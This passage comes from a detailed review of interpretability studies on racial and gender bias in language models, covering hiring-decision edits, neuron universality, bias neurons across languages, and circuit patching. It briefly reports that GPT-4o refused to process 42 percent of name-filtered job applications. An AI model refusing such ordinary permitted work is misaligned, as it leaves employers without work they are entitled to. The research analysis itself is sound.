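A few months earlier, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried a different kind of edit in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They tested Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B on short invented applications for university places and jobs, with names associated with Asian, Black, Latino and White people. Gemma admitted 62 percent of applicants with White names and 49.75 percent of those with Black names.

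For each application, the model makes a decision on the same qualifications for all four racial groups. The bias score is the standard deviation of those four decisions, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0, averaged over all applications and multiplied by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision and 50 if the model always accepts two groups and rejects the other two.

Instructions against discrimination did not help. One raised Gemma's bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34. Others lowered the score to zero by making the model reject every candidate, which is useless to an employer.

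The researchers then used distributed alignment search to find a "race subspace", a set of directions that together carry the effect of race. Suppose Connor and Lakesha apply with different qualifications. The method replaces the part of Connor's activation that lies in the subspace with the matching part of Lakesha's:

edited activation = Connor's part outside the subspace + Lakesha's part inside it

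Training adjusts the subspace to make the edited decision match the one the model would make if Connor's application carried Lakesha's name. The two decisions matched at most 85 percent of the time for Gemma and 72 percent for LLaMA.

To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan replaced the part of each applicant's representation that lies in the subspace with the average over all applicants. This lowered Gemma's bias score by 57 percent in admissions, from 13.54 to 5.75, and by 38 percent in hiring, from 8.55 to 5.31. For LLaMA, they reduced bias by 32 percent in admissions but could not reduce it in hiring.

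Removing the subspace found in the admissions task also appeared to work on hiring, cutting Gemma's bias score from 7.28 to 2.67. But removing a random subspace of the same size cut it to 3.95, so a large part of the improvement may have had little to do with race. When the researchers presented the application as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, the edit made Gemma reject nearly everyone. When they stated the applicant's race outright, the edit reduced bias, but replacing the whole activation with an average did about as well.

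### Why the two results differ

The experiments differ in almost every part of their design, so no single factor can account for the gap between them.

| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Models edited | Four, with 12 to 27 billion parameters | Two, with 2 and 3 billion parameters |
| Groups | Black and White, female and male | Asian, Black, Latino and White |
| Applications | Real résumés with company details | Short invented profiles |
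| Source of the edit | Difference between group averages | Training on the effect of swapping names |
| Size of the edit | One direction per attribute | 500 directions in Gemma, 1,000 in LLaMA |
| Place of the edit | Every token and layer | Last token at one layer |

Where the edit is made probably matters a great deal. Nguyen and Tan edited only the last token, so later attention heads could still read the applicant's name from earlier in the prompt. In one of their control experiments, replacing Gemma's entire activation at that point with an average over applicants barely changed the racial gap in admissions, so information about race must have reached the decision by another route. Karvonen and Marks closed off such routes by editing every token at every layer.

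The size of the edit and the way it was derived could explain the poor transfer between formats. Gemma's subspace takes up 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in its activations, so it could also contain information about qualifications or the layout of the prompt. Training can also fit the subspace to one template. Karvonen and Marks averaged over many scenarios, which tends to cancel out features specific to any one. Their larger models may also represent race more consistently, but neither study tested this separately.

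Some of the difference comes from how the researchers measured bias. Suppose that after an edit, a model accepts only the Black version of five résumés and only the White version of five others. The gap in interview rates is zero, but race still changed ten decisions, and all ten count toward Nguyen and Tan's score.

Nguyen and Tan's hiring result looks much better on Karvonen and Marks's measure. Before the edit, Gemma hired 69.5 percent of applicants with White names and 62 percent of those with Black names. Afterwards, it hired 66 and 67.5 percent. The gap went from 7.5 points in favour of White applicants to 1.5 points in favour of Black applicants, well within the range that Karvonen and Marks achieved. In admissions, though, the edit overcorrected, turning a 12.25-point advantage for White applicants into a 5.25-point disadvantage. Karvonen and Marks's small gaps could hide changes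 in both directions that cancel out, so it would be useful to know how many individual decisions still changed with the name after their edit.

### Evidence that the models use the direction

If two versions of a résumé get different decisions, and neutralising one direction makes the decisions agree, then the name's influence probably passed through that direction. This is better evidence of causal use than the mortgage experiment, which used pushes of up to 40 times the average difference. Karvonen and Marks's edit moves the average applicant in each group by only half the difference between the groups along u, and towards the other group rather than away from both.

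Karvonen and Marks report no control comparison with random directions or with directions computed from shuffled labels, which would have made the evidence stronger. Editing every token and layer adds up to a large intervention, and the change in Gemma-3 12B's interview rate shows that it can affect more than race and gender. But general damage would not easily explain why the gaps closed in all four models when three of them lost little or no accuracy on MMLU. The college test also makes a coincidence less likely. Together, these results make a good case that the models used information along these directions, though the directions may also include information associated with the names, such as social class.

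The experiment does not explain how a name raises or lowers the model's assessment of a candidate. Because the researchers edited all the layers together, they cannot tell which layers mattered or which components used the demographic information.

The name may change the model's estimate of the candidate's competence. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, computed an "expertise" direction from sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" and tested it on the same 111 résumés. Steering Gemma-2-9B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 78.4 to 52.7 percent. They also report that stating a person's race, gender or income can shift the model's activations along this direction. To connect the two findings, they would need to test whether the hiring gap disappears when the name changes but the expertise score is held fixed. Their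 results suggest that Llama models rely more on other attributes when hiring, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

Karvonen and Marks also explored whether analyzing models' internals could predict which ones would become biased when given realistic prompts. Models in which SAE features related to race or gender had more influence on the choice between Yes and No seemed to develop larger gaps. The researchers treat this only as a lead, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. Their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

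### Qualifications that go with gender or race

An edit can also remove information that an employer may legitimately use. Suppose 60 percent of the women applying for a nursing job have a licence, compared with 40 percent of the men. Licensed applicants average 3 along some direction and unlicensed applicants average 1, whatever their gender. Women then average 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and men average 1.8, only because of the licences.

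An edit that makes the averages for women and men equal must either remove the average difference between licensed and unlicensed applicants or create a difference between women and men with the same licence status. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable in linear erasure when the attribute and the task are statistically related. In the paper's tests on chest X-rays, equalising the averages separately among patients with and without the diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy that LEACE had lost. An employer could do the same for licensed and unlicensed nurses, but would have trouble with jobs where people disagree about who is qualified.

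*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) presents another method, designed to keep useful information while still making the overall group averages equal. A proof by He and colleagues shows that such a method must leave gender partly readable among applicants with the same qualifications whenever gender and qualifications are related.

Karvonen and Marks's experiment could not detect this problem. Each résumé appears with every type of name, so qualifications are unrelated to race and gender in the test, though they may be related among real applicants. Their edit also gives everyone the same position along the direction, which removes differences within each group as well as between groups. MMLU does not measure whether a model can judge a résumé, and the interview rate could stay the same even if the model selected different candidates. A better test would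 check whether the edited model still prefers clearly stronger résumés to weaker ones.

### Other groups and closed models

Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and White candidates and only women and men. With more than two groups, there is no single midpoint on a single line, because the averages for four racial groups, for example, can differ along up to three independent directions. Candidates can also face bias on grounds that the edit does not target. Wang and colleagues found that models selected disabled candidates 6 percent less often than otherwise identical ones, and that later training more than doubled this penalty. Neutralising race and gender would probably not reduce it.

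The edit also requires access to a model's activations. Karvonen and Marks showed that GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were biased when given realistic prompts, but could not test the edit on them. Even if the edit is lawful, an employer who uses such a model through an ordinary interface would depend on its developer to make it.

Such an employer can still remove names. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese-style résumés. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, but removing the name eliminated nearly all the advantage for women. The filter used to hide names also caused GPT-4o to refuse to process 42 percent of the filtered applications.

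Résumés also contain demographic cues other than names. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, found that models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed on anonymised résumés in Singapore, and that hobbies and activities helped them infer gender. An internal edit would be most valuable in these cases, since an employer cannot delete everything that might reveal a candidate's background. So far, Karvonen and Marks have shown that such an edit works for one of these subtler cues, a line about a college alumni group.

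## Whether the same components carry bias in other models, languages and retrained versions

Karvonen and Marks closed the hiring gaps in four models, but they computed new directions for each one. Their method carried over, and nothing in the experiment required the models to have any particular component in common. Someone who says that a finding about bias generalizes could be making any of these claims:

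- The same method works in another model.
- The same layers matter there.
- The same units (neurons, attention heads or connections) matter there.

Evidence that findings about bias carry over from one model to another is strongest for the search method, weaker for the layers and weakest for individual neurons. Suppose silencing neuron 4,210 in layer 31 of one model reduces gender bias. If the method carries over, a colleague can repeat the search on a second model and find some neurons with a similar effect. If those neurons are also in the same layers, the colleague can search only near the output. The colleague can skip the search and silence a known neuron only if the individual neurons carry over.

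### Why neuron numbers do not carry over

An MLP block adds up the contributions of its neurons. If x is the vector the block reads, w and c are a neuron's input weights and constant, σ is the fixed function and v is the neuron's output vector,

block's output = σ(w₁·x + c₁)v₁ + σ(w₂·x + c₂)v₂ + …

The order of neurons within a layer doesn't matter because the model sums their contributions. If an engineer swapped all the weights of neurons 1 and 2, the model would produce the same text, but any published result about neuron 1 would now apply to neuron 2. This is also true of the many newer models that give each neuron a second set of input weights.

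Training starts from random weights, so each neuron's role depends partly on chance. Even if two models have the same design and training text, there is no reason to expect a neuron for women's names to be in the same position in both. Models with different designs also have different numbers of neurons. Gemma-3-4B has about 348,000 and Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000.

Fine-tuning is different because it starts from a trained model and keeps every neuron in the same position. For example, the mathematics and vision versions of Qwen2.5-7B come from the same model. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) found 6,312 units that were active on inference tasks in at least one of the two, and 74.5 percent of them were active in both. The paper uses "neuron" broadly, and most of the shared units are in the attention part of the network.

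### Universal neurons

To match neurons across separately trained models, researchers can check whether they fire on the same text. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, did this with five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the most closely correlated neuron in each of the other four. Some correlation would arise by chance, so they also looked for the best match among random mixtures of neurons, and computed

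excess correlation = average best match among neurons − average best match among mixtures

A neuron with averages of 0.75 and 0.20 would score 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (just over 1 percent) met that threshold, compared with about 4 percent in GPT-2 small.

These percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the test with five copies of GPT-2 small. Three-quarters of the way through training, 5.7 percent of neurons passed at a cutoff of 0.5, 11.3 percent at 0.4 and 2.4 percent at 0.6. Even at 0.4, nearly nine in ten neurons had no close counterpart. The copies had the same design and training data, a setup Gurnee and colleagues chose so that their result would be a rough upper limit for models that differ more.

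Components may be harder to match across larger models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that as models grow, the number of neurons that recur across models increases, but they make up a smaller share of all neurons.

Many of the universal neurons respond to something simple, such as a particular word, an initial letter or a comma in the previous token. Others respond to a topic, such as medicine or places in Latin America. A neuron that responds to Latin American places could contribute to bias about nationality, but researchers would also need to show that it pushes each model's answers in the same direction.

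Two models with no matching neurons could still represent gender in much the same way, through a similar direction that different neurons contribute to in each model. This may be why the hiring edit worked in four models.

### The 2026 case for studying single neurons

Researchers moved from neurons to SAEs largely because many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) challenged that view with what it calls a working hypothesis. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, called poles. In Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of the poles appeared to have one main job, and another 7 percent had two related ones. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons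 as with SAE features.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on another Qwen model. They had a second model predict from a short description of a neuron whether the neuron would fire on a passage. Its predictions were 95 percent accurate when the alternative was random text.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reports that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John.

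This work is mainly about whether people can understand a given model's neurons, but it also suggests a better way to look for their counterparts in other models. The correlation test compares neurons only by when they fire, so it could miss a pair that fire on different texts but add the same word. If researchers can describe what each neuron adds, they can match neurons on that as well.

Researchers still dispute how far the new results extend. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that Tigges and colleagues' sparsity figures come from one model, and reports tests of 23 others. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. If larger models divide the same work among more neurons, one-to-one matches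 will be harder to find. According to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

### One search in three models and four languages

Gamboa and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether a method for finding bias neurons works across other models and languages. They applied IG², the gradient method that Liu and colleagues had used on BERT and RoBERTa, to three newer models in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They took prompts from each language's version of CrowS-Pairs. In one, the model filled the blank in "____ are always too sensitive about things", and the researchers measured the gap between "Women" and "Men". They zeroed the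 500 neurons that contributed most to such gaps, then measured bias on ambiguous BBQ questions in each language.

| Bias score before → after | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.37 → 0.05 | 0.54 → 0.48 | 0.40 → 0.36 |
| Chinese | 0.62 → 0.12 | 0.62 → 0.46 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
| German | 0.21 → −0.01 | 0.58 → 0.37 | 0.55 → 0.52 |
| Filipino | 0.34 → 0.00 | 0.58 → 0.48 | 0.41 → 0.18 |
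| All | 0.47 → 0.07 | 0.60 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.29 |
| Reduction, all | 85% | 22% | 26% |

The score fell in all 12 combinations, which is good evidence that the method is useful beyond the older English models. The size of the drop was much less consistent. German had the largest percentage reduction in Llama and Gemma but the smallest in Olmo.

The scores cover only the 150 stereotypes on which each model was initially most biased. Some will have been included partly because of how the model happened to answer those questions, so almost any change to the model would tend to lower their scores. Zeroing 500 random neurons would show how much of the reduction this explains, but the researchers report no such test.

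A second method, activation probability entropy, offers a partial substitute by selecting neurons that fire mainly on one kind of biased sentence. Zeroing those neurons lowered bias by 20 percent in Llama, 1 percent in Gemma and 5 percent in Olmo, so the disturbance from zeroing neurons probably does not by itself explain the larger reductions with IG². The comparison is imperfect because neurons that fire on few sentences may also have little effect on anything else.

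Llama's 85 percent reduction is the least convincing, because the model also lost the most ability. Gamboa and colleagues tested general knowledge in the same four languages with four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points in Llama, 4.4 in Gemma and 1.5 in Olmo. Guessing would score 25 percent, so Llama lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing when it fell from 53.5 to 43.2 percent. Gemma lost about 14 percent of its advantage and Olmo about 9 percent.

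A model that guesses also gets a BBQ bias score near zero, so Llama's scores in German and Filipino could reflect damage to the model as well as less stereotyping. Its accuracy on the questions that give enough information to answer would help to distinguish the two, but the bias score uses only the ambiguous questions.

The choice of 500 neurons also affects the comparison between models. Gamboa and colleagues took the number from a study of how models share concepts across languages and used it for all three models. If a stereotype were spread over 2,000 neurons in one model and 400 in another, the first model would show a smaller reduction, even if the search worked equally well in both.

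### Overlap between languages

Within one model, neuron numbers are comparable, so researchers can check whether prompts in different languages lead to the same neurons. Gamboa and colleagues repeated the search for each language separately and calculated

overlap = neurons on both lists / 500

The overlap ranged from 33 neurons (6.6 percent) between Chinese and Filipino in Olmo to 153 neurons (30.6 percent) between English and Chinese in Llama. The researchers conclude that the neurons for each language are largely distinct.

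These overlaps are far above chance. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, so two random lists of 500 would share on average

500 × 500 / 458,752 ≈ 0.54 neurons

or about 0.11 percent of each list. That baseline is too low, because most of the neurons IG² selected in Llama are in the last two layers. If all of them were, the search would in effect be choosing from 28,672 neurons, and two random lists would share about 8.7 neurons, or 1.7 percent. The overlap between Chinese and Filipino in Llama was 12 percent, or 60 neurons, about seven times that higher baseline.

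The shared neurons may not be specific to bias, though. Every prompt had a blank for the model to fill with a word, so a neuron that generally helps fill blanks could appear on several lists. Yu and Ananiadou's search picked up such neurons. Running the same search on neutral pairs of answers, such as "coffee" and "tea", would show how many of the shared neurons are related to the fill-in-the-blank format.

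The neurons found in only one language are also hard to interpret without knowing how repeatable the search is. Running it separately on two halves of the English prompts would produce different lists too. If those lists shared only 40 percent of their neurons, a 31 percent overlap between English and Chinese would be close to the most anyone could expect.

Gamboa and colleagues found the highest overlaps between English and Chinese and low ones for pairs that included Filipino. They infer that models encode bias more similarly in languages with plenty of training text. This may be right, but the Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexual orientation, while those in the other languages also covered religion, age, nationality, disability and social class. Liu and colleagues had found that changing the groups in a prompt could lead to an almost entirely different set of neurons. Some of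 the apparent difference between languages may therefore come from the difference in topics. Gamboa and colleagues could check this by limiting the prompts in all four languages to gender and sexual orientation.

A more direct test would be to silence the neurons found with English prompts and measure bias in German. Two lists of neurons can overlap little and still affect the same answers, and a developer who can only search in English needs to know whether silencing those neurons also reduces bias in other languages.

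### Overlap between kinds of bias

The overlaps between kinds of bias were higher, from 11.4 to 80.8 percent. This may be partly because each list came from prompts in several languages, so comparing age with disability, for example, held the languages roughly constant.

Gamboa and colleagues propose that gender, nationality and social class are central to how models handle bias, because the neurons for these categories overlap most with those for other categories. The averages for the three models only partly support this.

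| Average overlap with the other six kinds | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 34.5% | 36.5% | 44.4% |
| Nationality | 38.2% | 60.1% | 39.7% |
| Social class | 38.8% | 59.0% | 41.5% |
| Sexual orientation | 28.5% | 59.9% | 37.3% |
| Religion | 22.4% | 50.5% | 48.6% |
| Age | 25.5% | 47.6% | 42.4% |
| Disability | 14.2% | 49.8% | 38.6% |

The proposal fits Llama well, but in Gemma gender has the lowest average of all seven, and in Olmo religion has the highest. In Gemma, a developer who silences gender neurons therefore has less reason than in Llama to expect other biases to fall as well.

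### Are the late layers always the ones that matter?

In Llama-3.1-8B, IG² selected neurons mostly from layers 31 and 32, the last two. Gamboa and colleagues report that many of their observations about layers in Llama also apply to Gemma and Olmo. They cite earlier studies that found biased attention heads in the last four layers of GPT-2 and the last third of models such as GPT-J and Llama. Martra and colleagues also found their highest neuron scores in the final layer of all three models they tested.

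Some of this agreement may come from the methods. IG² measures the gap between the probabilities of two words, which favours neurons that directly raise or lower those probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues found that such neurons become common after the halfway point in all five copies of GPT-2 medium, and that neurons which suppress particular words are concentrated at the very end. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed much the same pattern. A search for neurons that separate "Women" from "Men" as the next word would therefore tend to find them in the late layers, even if the model had formed the stereotyped association much earlier.

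Studies using other methods found effects in different layers. Sun and colleagues reduced biased word associations most when they copied racial information into early layers. Steering changed mortgage decisions when applied to middle layers in Gemma but later layers in Qwen, and it favoured different groups in the two models. Even in the IG² results, neurons for disability bias in Llama were more concentrated in early layers, including 1, 2, 7, 8 and 11.

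The claim about layers therefore holds fairly well for a given kind of search, but it does not justify examining only the last few layers in an audit.

### Us-versus-them circuits in four models

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked at connections rather than neurons. They studied "us-versus-them" bias, a tendency to write more positively about a group labelled "we" in the prompt than about one labelled "they". Their 660 prompts covered 165 identities, including women, Muslims, poor people, cricket fans and crypto investors. In a typical prompt, the model had to continue the text "Consider yourself liberals. We are so".

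They scored each continuation by adding up the probabilities of happy words among the model's top predictions and subtracting those of unhappy words. They then used edge attribution patching to estimate how much each connection, or edge, contributed to the score. To make the altered prompts, they mainly replaced the identity with the meaningless word "abc".

The score measures how positive a continuation is, not bias between groups. By the printed formula, all four models scored higher on the "they" prompts than on the "we" prompts. The expected gap appeared only in 30-token continuations, where all four models wrote more positively about "we". The circuits come from the one-word test, so they may relate more to positive language in general than to favouring one's own group.

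Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias is localized in a small set of edges. One of their tests kept only the 30 highest-ranked edges and compared the resulting score with the full model's. They report the size of the difference but not its direction. If the circuit scored lower than the full model, which is the natural reading, these are the shares it recovered:

| Model | Full score, "we" prompts | Difference with 30 edges | Share recovered, "we" | Share recovered, "they" |
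|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 14% | 24% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 19% | 15% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 36% | 29% |

Recovering 39 percent of a score with 30 of 32,491 edges is impressive, and so is recovering 36 percent with 30 of 542,257. But the researchers call the recovered portion substantial for all four models, even though most of the score depends on edges outside the circuit in every case. They also rank Llama-2 first on the "we" prompts because its difference is the smallest, but its full score is also the smallest, and it ranks third when the difference is measured as a share of the full score.

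Their other evidence for localization is that removing the top 5 percent of edges eliminated about 90 percent or more of the attribution score in most cases. But the researchers ranked the edges by attribution score, so the top edges were bound to account for much of the total. Five percent is also a lot of edges, about 27,000 in each Llama model.

### Random edges and lost ability

A better test is to patch the top edges and measure the bias score itself. Prama and colleagues did this and compared the results with patching the same number of randomly chosen active edges. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

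| Top 1 percent of edges | Bias reduction, selected edges | Bias reduction, random edges | Rise in perplexity, selected | Rise in perplexity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% | 1.6% | 440 | 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2,020 | 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% | 6.3% | 6,256 | 8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% | 9.9% | 101,349 | 303,301 |

The selected edges reduced the score two to four times as much as the random ones and raised perplexity less. This is reasonable evidence that the search found edges with a particular connection to the score.

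The bias reductions are smaller than one would expect from removing a localized bias. In GPT-2 Small, patching even the top 10 percent of edges lowered the score by only 14.8 percent. A partial explanation is that patching replaces activations with those from the "abc" prompt, so it removes only what depends on the identity. If the model also tends to write happy words after "We are so" regardless of the identity, that tendency will still contribute to the score.

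A bigger problem is that patching the edges damaged the models. Llama-3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a model that considered all of them equally likely would have a perplexity of 128,256. With the top 1 percent of edges patched, Llama-3's perplexity was little better than that. It could no longer predict ordinary text, so a lower bias score means little. Its performance on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, fell by 54 percent with the selected edges patched and 50 percent with the random ones.

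The perplexity figures for larger interventions need checking. With 5 percent of the selected edges patched, the reported increases for GPT-2 Large, Llama-2 and Llama-3 are 24,092.63, 35,092.63 and 47,092.63. Three different models are very unlikely to produce the same last five digits. The figures for 10 percent have a similar pattern.

Prama and colleagues conclude that the edges behind the bias also contribute to general language processing, and they don't recommend patching as a repair. Patching random edges did similar damage, so at least some of the damage comes from patching so many edges at once.

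### What survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning leaves every component in place, so Prama and colleagues could compare the top 300 edges before and after. They fine-tuned each model separately on the complete works of Shakespeare, which have nothing to do with the test prompts, and on examples intended to reduce us-versus-them bias.

GPT-2 Small changed little, keeping 88 to 92 percent of its top edges after training on Shakespeare and 98 percent after debiasing. The larger models changed much more. After training on Shakespeare, Llama-2 kept only 2 percent of its top edges for "we" prompts, or about 6 of 300, and GPT-2 Large kept 10 percent of its top edges for "they" prompts. Llama-3 kept about half of its top edges after training on Shakespeare, but after debiasing it kept none of those for "we" prompts.

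Two random lists of 300 edges from the Llama models would share about 0.05 percent of their edges, so even a 2 percent overlap is above chance. But almost none of the edges located in the original Llama-2 would still have been useful after fine-tuning on unrelated plays.

The instability may come partly from how the edges are ranked. After debiasing, Llama-3 kept none of its top edges for "we" prompts but 84 percent of its top edges for both kinds of prompt combined. It would be surprising if debiasing completely reorganised one half of a behaviour but left most of the whole intact. Like the language overlaps, this result lacks a baseline from repeating the search on the same unchanged model with different prompts.

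Prama and colleagues also note that the lists for "we" and "they" prompts overlap less in larger models, from 76 percent in GPT-2 Small to 33 percent in Llama-3. They caution against treating this as a general law. Their caution is justified, because Llama-2 and Llama-3 have overlaps of 51 and 33 percent respectively, even though they are nearly the same size and have the same number of edges.

Studies of neurons have found more stability. Nandan and colleagues followed GPT-2 small through its original training and found that more than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and more than 90 percent in the last two layers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its original version and found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had.

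These findings are compatible with large changes in the ranking of edges, because a neuron can keep adding the same word while its effect on a given answer grows or shrinks. A description of what a neuron does may therefore stay accurate longer than a list of which components matter most for a bias.

The distribution of bias neurons across layers may be even more stable. Gamboa and colleagues repeated their search at eight points in Olmo's post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The distribution hardly changed, and they infer that models learn how to encode bias mostly before this stage. But they compared the number of bias neurons in each layer, so the individual neurons could have changed without affecting the result. A stable distribution also doesn't mean that the model's behaviour is stable. Wang and colleagues found that post-training made the advantages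 for Black and female candidates in hiring about five times as large.

A developer who relies on a list of bias neurons should therefore repeat the search after every round of training. For models of the size Gamboa and colleagues tested, a full IG² search over all four languages and seven kinds of bias took only 9 to 13 hours on an A100, a 2020 Nvidia data-centre chip.

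## Whether a finding on one task holds on another

A component that carries racial bias when a model matches words to groups may not affect the model's loan decisions. The first task requires a racial label and the second a Yes or No, and the two answers can depend on different parts of the network. Ahsan and Wallace, for example, found that removing race features changed the fictional patients a model generated but hardly affected its clinical decisions.

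A component that does affect the loan decision may also have legitimate uses. To translate "Maria is tired" into Spanish, a model has to recognise that Maria is usually a woman's name. If the component that does this also makes the model assume that Maria is a nurse, removing it will reduce the stereotyping but also harm the translation.

### Five labelling tasks

Shan and Mueller tested for both problems by giving Gemma-2-9B lists of eight words and asking it to write a label after each one.

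| Words | Labels | Is the association legitimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Black, White, Asian or Hispanic | Yes |
| Names | Male or Female | Yes |
| Professions | Black, White, Asian or Hispanic | No |
| Professions | Male or Female | No |
| Professions | Five levels of education, from high school to doctorate | Sometimes |

They used 400 names, 50 for each combination of race and gender, and 41 professions. Each profession appeared eight times per task.

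For each task, Shan and Mueller selected 100 sparse autoencoder features at every layer in two ways. To find features that the model uses, they used attribution, which relies on gradients, much like IG², to estimate how much a feature changes the log-probability of the model's answer. To find features that encode a group, they used correlation, which measures how closely a feature's activation tracks a group label. They also tested the features on both lists, and those only on the attribution list.

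They then set the selected features to zero and reran the model on the task used for the search and on related tasks.

### Measuring stereotypes and recognition together

For names, the score is the percentage of correct labels. For professions, Shan and Mueller used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers are from a reference distribution:

KL = Σ P(label) × log(P(label) / R(label))

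P is the share of answers that gave a label, and R is that label's share in the reference. For race and gender, the reference gives every label an equal share. For education, the reference comes from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data on each profession. The reported figures fit a base-2 logarithm, which makes the highest possible score 1 for gender and 2 for race.

Suppose the model labels "nurse" as female in seven of eight answers. Then

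KL = 7/8 × log₂(0.875 / 0.5) + 1/8 × log₂(0.125 / 0.5) = 0.71 − 0.25 = 0.46

| "Female" answers out of 8 | KL |
|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.00 |

As on BBQ, a model that guesses at random scores close to zero. Name recognition uses the same prompt format and labels, so it helps to show whether an ablation has reduced the model to guessing. A successful ablation lowers the KL for professions and leaves name accuracy unchanged.

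### Which features reduced stereotypes

| Features removed | Accuracy on names | KL for professions |
|---|---|---|
| **Race:** none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| From names, by attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| From names, by correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| From names, on both lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| From professions, by attribution | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| From professions, by correlation | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| **Gender:** none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
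| From names, by attribution | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| From professions, by attribution | 87.3% | 0.662 |

The best result for race came from removing features that Shan and Mueller had found with names and chosen by attribution. This cut the KL for professions by 34 percent and lowered accuracy on names by only 2 points, which is good evidence that a model can lose part of a racial stereotype and still recognise which groups use which names. The finding also carried over from one task to another, since removing these features reduced stereotypes about professions more than removing the features found with professions did.

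Shan and Mueller report no test with randomly chosen features, but the correlation lists are a partial substitute because they also contain 100 features per layer. Removing the listed features raised the racial KL, so deleting that many features does not automatically lower it.

The effects of removing different features do not necessarily add together. Removing every feature on the attribution list reduced racial bias, but removing only those also on the correlation list nearly doubled it, to 1.784 out of a possible 2. The improvement was also uneven across professions. The KL divergence fell by 1.45 for sheriffs and 1.27 for engineers, but rose by 0.36 for janitors and 0.26 for carpenters.

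The gender result is much weaker than it looks from the 6 percent reduction, which probably comes almost entirely from three changed answers out of 328. Nearly all of the professions kept exactly the same score, and CEOs, supervisors and cooks account for almost the entire drop in the average. The KL fell by 0.54 for CEOs and for supervisors, which is what happens when one of eight identical answers changes, and by 0.59 for cooks, which fits one changed answer out of seven valid ones.

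### Why one ablation made education worse

For education, the ranking of the two selection methods reversed. Removing the correlation features lowered the KL from 1.692 to 1.172, while removing the attribution features raised it to 2.969.

Shan and Mueller call the failure "prior collapse". Without the attribution features, the model answered "Bachelor" for almost everything. Its answers for teachers went from 75 percent bachelor's and 25 percent master's to all bachelor's. For counselors, the share of master's degrees fell from 75 percent to zero. Their explanation is that these features help the model choose an answer for a particular profession, so without them it gives the most common answer in its training data. This greatly increases the KL. If 10 percent of the people in a profession have a bachelor's as their highest degree, a model that always answers "Bachelor" scores log₂(1/0.1)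 = 3.3 for that profession.

The same ablation lowered the KL for gender from 0.686 to 0.619 and for race from 0.910 to 0.821. The gender result was better than that from removing any of the features Shan and Mueller had selected with gender tasks. A researcher who tested only race and gender would have called the ablation a success. Removing attribution features for gender and professions also did damage in the other direction, raising the education KL to 2.266.

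After the correlation ablation, the KL for education was lower, but the model's answers about lawyers were less accurate. American lawyers normally need a law degree that counts as a doctorate. The model gave lawyers a doctorate in 43 percent of its answers, down from 100 percent, and a bachelor's degree in 29 percent.

### A new format and a new task

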